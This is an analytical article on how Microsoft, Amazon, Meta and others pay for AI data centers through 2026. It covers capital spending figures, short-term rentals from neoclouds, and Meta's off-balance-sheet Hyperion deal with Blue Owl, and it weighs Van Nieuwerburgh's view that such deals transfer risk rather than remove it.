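In April 2024, the Times reported that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent a combined total of more than $32 billion on data centers and other capital costs in three months. Slashdot's *In Race To Build AI, Tech Plans a Big Plumbing Upgrade* (2024) quotes that article at length. *Tech bosses preach patience as they spend and spend on AI* (Kumar, 2024) reposted the opening of an August Times article, which reported that Meta's planned spending for the year had risen from more than $30 billion to at least $37 billion. Neither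 repost names a Times reporter, so the articles can be attributed to the newspaper but not specifically to Weise.

By April 2026, The New York Times put the quarterly total for those three companies and Amazon at more than $130 billion. Amazon accounted for $43 billion of that, and the original three for more than $87 billion, up from $32 billion two years earlier.

Microsoft's spending did not rise steadily. Prowly credits Weise with two 2025 stories about the company's results. The earlier one was titled "Microsoft Moderates A.I. Spending as Profit Increases 18%". The later one covered Microsoft's $27.2 billion profit, and according to its subheading, the results were expected to ease investors' worries about AI spending. Any relief was brief. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the September 2025 quarter, 74 percent more than a year earlier, and its shares fell, according to The Ticker, a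 student newspaper citing the Times's coverage. Spending reached $37.5 billion in the December 2025 quarter and $41 billion in the June 2026 quarter.

The results of late October 2026 drew opposite reactions for the two companies:

| Quarter | Capital spending | Cloud growth over a year | Shares after hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $34.9 billion | 40% | Down 3% |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | $45.2 billion | 48% | Up about 2.5% |
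| Amazon, September 2026 | $75.9 billion | 39% | Down 7% |

Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft's cloud grew faster than analysts had predicted and its spending was lower. Hood also expected free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027. Amazon's cloud beat forecasts too, but Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that the company's advertising growth and its profit forecast for the holiday quarter fell short. Concern about data centers was therefore not the only reason Amazon's shares fell.

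Microsoft's restraint was also smaller than it looked. Its total spending rose by 30 percent over the year, but the cash part more than doubled to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The gap between the two figures, which consists largely of finance leases, shrank from at least $15 billion to under $6 billion. This is consistent with the July accounting change, which keeps more leases out of the total. Late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies also held spending down. Hood expected spending of more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

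Amazon, by contrast, raised its planned 2026 spending from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, compared with $128 billion in 2025, D'Innocenzio reported. It expects spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

### The case for worry and the companies' answer

Cash is the most immediate concern. Amazon's free cash flow was already deeply negative, and Meta's turned negative in the latest quarter. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, projects that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, he expects that spending to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow, or get somebody else to pay.

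The short life of chips makes the problem more urgent. About three quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft spent in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Even spread over six years, the longest life Microsoft uses for servers, those purchases would add about $5.6 billion to its yearly depreciation, and four such quarters would add more than $22 billion a year. Microsoft can afford that, having made $45.9 billion of operating income in the quarter, but it would have to keep taking the charge even if customers left.

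A few AI developers also account for much of the promised revenue. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to suppliers of computing power, including the $110 billion it must pay Amazon by April 2036. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Some of Amazon's revenue from Anthropic may therefore be money that Amazon supplied, although its investment is far smaller than the $110 billion.

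Microsoft depends on OpenAI in a similar way. Its contracted future revenue rose 73 percent in a year, an increase of roughly $286 billion, to $677 billion, according to its results release, *FY27 Q1*. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft came just after the start of that period and would account for most of the increase.

The companies reply that they cannot build fast enough. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood told analysts in October 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. AWS had $578 billion in unfilled orders.

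AWS's profit is better evidence than either remark. Amazon reported that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, and its operating margin from about 35 percent to 39 percent. Those profits, which are calculated after depreciation on equipment already in use, weaken the simplest version of the worry, that Amazon is building computers nobody will pay for.

There is less reassurance about the early 2030s, when chips bought in 2026 should still be earning money. Today's shortage of computing power is weak evidence of what prices will be by then. Advance reservations of capacity help only as long as the customer can pay, and the sums are smaller than they look. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, while Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone. Jassy forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40 percent in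 both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from the current rate of $184 billion would take growth of 18 percent a year for ten years or 40 percent a year for five.

### Renting from neoclouds

Companies can limit their exposure by renting for a few years instead of building for decades. In December 2025, Weise and Tan described how Microsoft came to do this. It began pausing some construction in the fall of 2024, while renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI, though a spokesperson denied the two were connected. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, but it let OpenAI start using other suppliers, including Oracle.

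A year later, Microsoft was short of capacity and turned to neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies that build AI data centers and rent out the computers. It agreed to pay $17 billion to Nebius, $23 billion to Nscale and $10 billion to Iren, a former bitcoin miner, and signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Lambda. Such contracts typically last three to five years.

The first three deals total $50 billion. That is probably a modest part of what Microsoft has promised to rent, since as of June 2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

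A neocloud takes on more risk when its contract is shorter than the useful life of its chips. In the earlier example, the neocloud spends $30 billion on chips and buildings and rents them out for $7 billion a year. A five-year contract would last as long as the chips and cover the outlay, before interest and running costs. A three-year contract would bring in only $21 billion. The neocloud would then have to find another customer for three-year-old chips, and if AI demand had fallen, it might not earn enough to repay its lenders.

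Neoclouds could also be the first to lose business. In a March draft of the Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out that the big technology companies own many of their data centers and might move work into them if demand fell, leaving the rented ones empty. Amazon, by contrast, would still own its New Carlisle campus if Anthropic needed less computing, and would be protected by Anthropic's minimum payments.

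CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has little margin for error. Weise and Tan reported that it was borrowing billions of dollars, much of it at interest rates of 10 percent or more, and wrote that it had in effect tied its future to OpenAI. CoreWeave's spokesperson replied that no customer accounted for more than 35 percent of its contracted future revenue. But the company could be more dependent on OpenAI than that figure suggests, because Microsoft and Google also rent from CoreWeave and supply some of that computing to OpenAI. The spokesperson would not say how much of CoreWeave's computing power OpenAI would end up using.

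Microsoft keeps some of the risk in these deals. It has to pay for the full term whether or not it needs the computers, and it depends on its suppliers to deliver on time. Late deliveries reduced its spending in the September 2026 quarter but also left it with less to sell while customers were waiting.

### Meta's Louisiana deal

Meta's arrangement for Hyperion, a data center in northeastern Louisiana, is more elaborate. Meta created a special purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor LLC, a separate company that exists to own the data center and borrow for it. Meta also brought in Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm.

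Blue Owl owns 80 percent of the project and Meta owns the other 20 percent, Fortune (2025) reported. Weise and Tan's statement that Blue Owl was "on the hook for 80% of the financing" could suggest that it also put in most of the money, but Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft puts the price of its stake at about $2.5 billion, or some 8 percent of a project worth around $30 billion. Another $27 billion came from bonds. Pimco, an asset manager, sold them to insurers, pension funds, endowments and financial advisers, according to Weise and Tan, and BlackRock also bought some.

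Bondholders want rent for as long as they are owed money, and their bonds run until 2049. Meta did not want to commit for that long, so the deal uses five consecutive four-year leases, which start in 2029, when Hyperion should open, and end in 2049. Meta can leave at the end of any lease, first in 2033.

A residual value guarantee made this acceptable to lenders. If Meta leaves, the campus goes up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, according to *The coming debt deluge?* in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. Counted from 2029, the guarantee lasts until 2045, the last date on which Meta could decline to renew.

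Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, and the guaranteed minimum and the remaining debt are both $25 billion, an invented figure. If the campus sells for $28 billion, the bondholders get their money back, the owners share $3 billion and Meta owes nothing more. If it sells for $10 billion, Meta pays the missing $15 billion, so the bondholders still get their money back, but Blue Owl and Meta lose their ownership stakes. Meta would have lost the same $15 billion if it had owned the whole campus and borrowed $25 billion against it.

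Blue Owl can therefore lose its $2.5 billion, but most of the loss beyond that falls on Meta. The bondholders are at risk mainly if Meta cannot pay. Lenders seem to have understood the deal this way. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among them. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. By summer 2026, investors were pricing the bonds more like US government debt than a bet on AI, according to PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026).

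Meta probably keeps the chips as well. Hyperion will have a capacity of about two gigawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, the buildings and power equipment for a campus that size come to $26 billion, close to the amount in the deal, and the computing equipment would cost another $56 billion. If Meta pays for the computing equipment itself, the outside investors have financed the third of the project that lasts longest, leaving Meta with the part that loses value fastest.

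Solomon Feig, a private lender whom Weise and Tan interviewed, said that Meta was "renting risk." The bonds yield 6.58 percent, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow in its own name. He estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta will cover it through its rent.

In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet and leaves the later leases and the guarantee out of its accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh explained on a Brookings podcast that a company records such obligations only when they are at least about 70 percent likely, according to the Chinese transcript in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. If Meta is as likely to leave as to stay, neither obligation reaches that threshold.

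Van Nieuwerburgh nevertheless says that one of the two is certain to arise. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. But Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for AI was weak, and a huge data center would then be hard to sell.

### How far the risk has moved

Weise and Tan argue that the biggest companies are pushing some of the risk of the AI boom onto smaller companies and their lenders. The evidence supports this for the neoclouds, which own chips that may outlast their contracts, but much less for Hyperion, the article's most detailed example. The reporters include S&P Global's view that Meta had promised enough cash to effectively repay the debt, which undercuts the headline's claim that companies are "offloading" the risks.

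Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion about the wider market, that deals like these "transform rather than eliminate risk." Shivaram Rajgopal, the accounting professor in Weise and Tan's article, had made the same point by comparing risk to toothpaste, which comes out somewhere else when you press the tube.

Van Nieuwerburgh adds that debt makes the owners' stake riskier. Borrowing paid for about 90 percent of Hyperion, while Meta's ratio of debt to assets was about 25 percent at the end of 2025. With so little of the owners' money in a project, a 10 percent fall in its cash flow could wipe out their stake, and a further fall would cause losses for the lenders unless somebody had guaranteed the debt.

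Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of the whole market are less certain than his account of this one contract. The September paper projects $10.3 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of gross domestic product a year, up from 2.8 percent in the March draft. Both estimates depend on developers completing data centers that are still only planned, and he warns that shortages of chips and power could stop some of them.

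The two professors differ more over history. Rajgopal told Weise and Tan that he thought accountants had already solved the problem of debts hidden off the books, and likened its return to "Groundhog Day." Van Nieuwerburgh sees a resemblance to the vehicles banks used before the 2008 financial crisis, but also an important difference. Those vehicles funded long-term mortgages with short-term loans, and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. Hyperion's bonds last as long as its leases, so its lenders cannot suddenly demand repayment. This makes a rapid collapse less likely there, though it would not help a neocloud whose chips lost their value before it repaid its loans.

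Banks could still lose a lot. By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, investors and banks have lent about $1.4 trillion through such structures, and banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. Losses that stop banks from lending, as in 2008, damage the rest of the economy more than losses that fall on shareholders, as most did when the dot-com bubble burst in 2001. Van Nieuwerburgh does not call the AI boom a bubble, and says nobody yet has the data to tell whether a downturn would look more like 2001 or 2008.

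He wants companies to disclose who owns each large project, who holds its debt, who signed the lease and who guaranteed it. Outsiders can already answer most of those questions for Hyperion, but far fewer for a privately held neocloud, as Nscale was when Microsoft agreed to pay it $23 billion.
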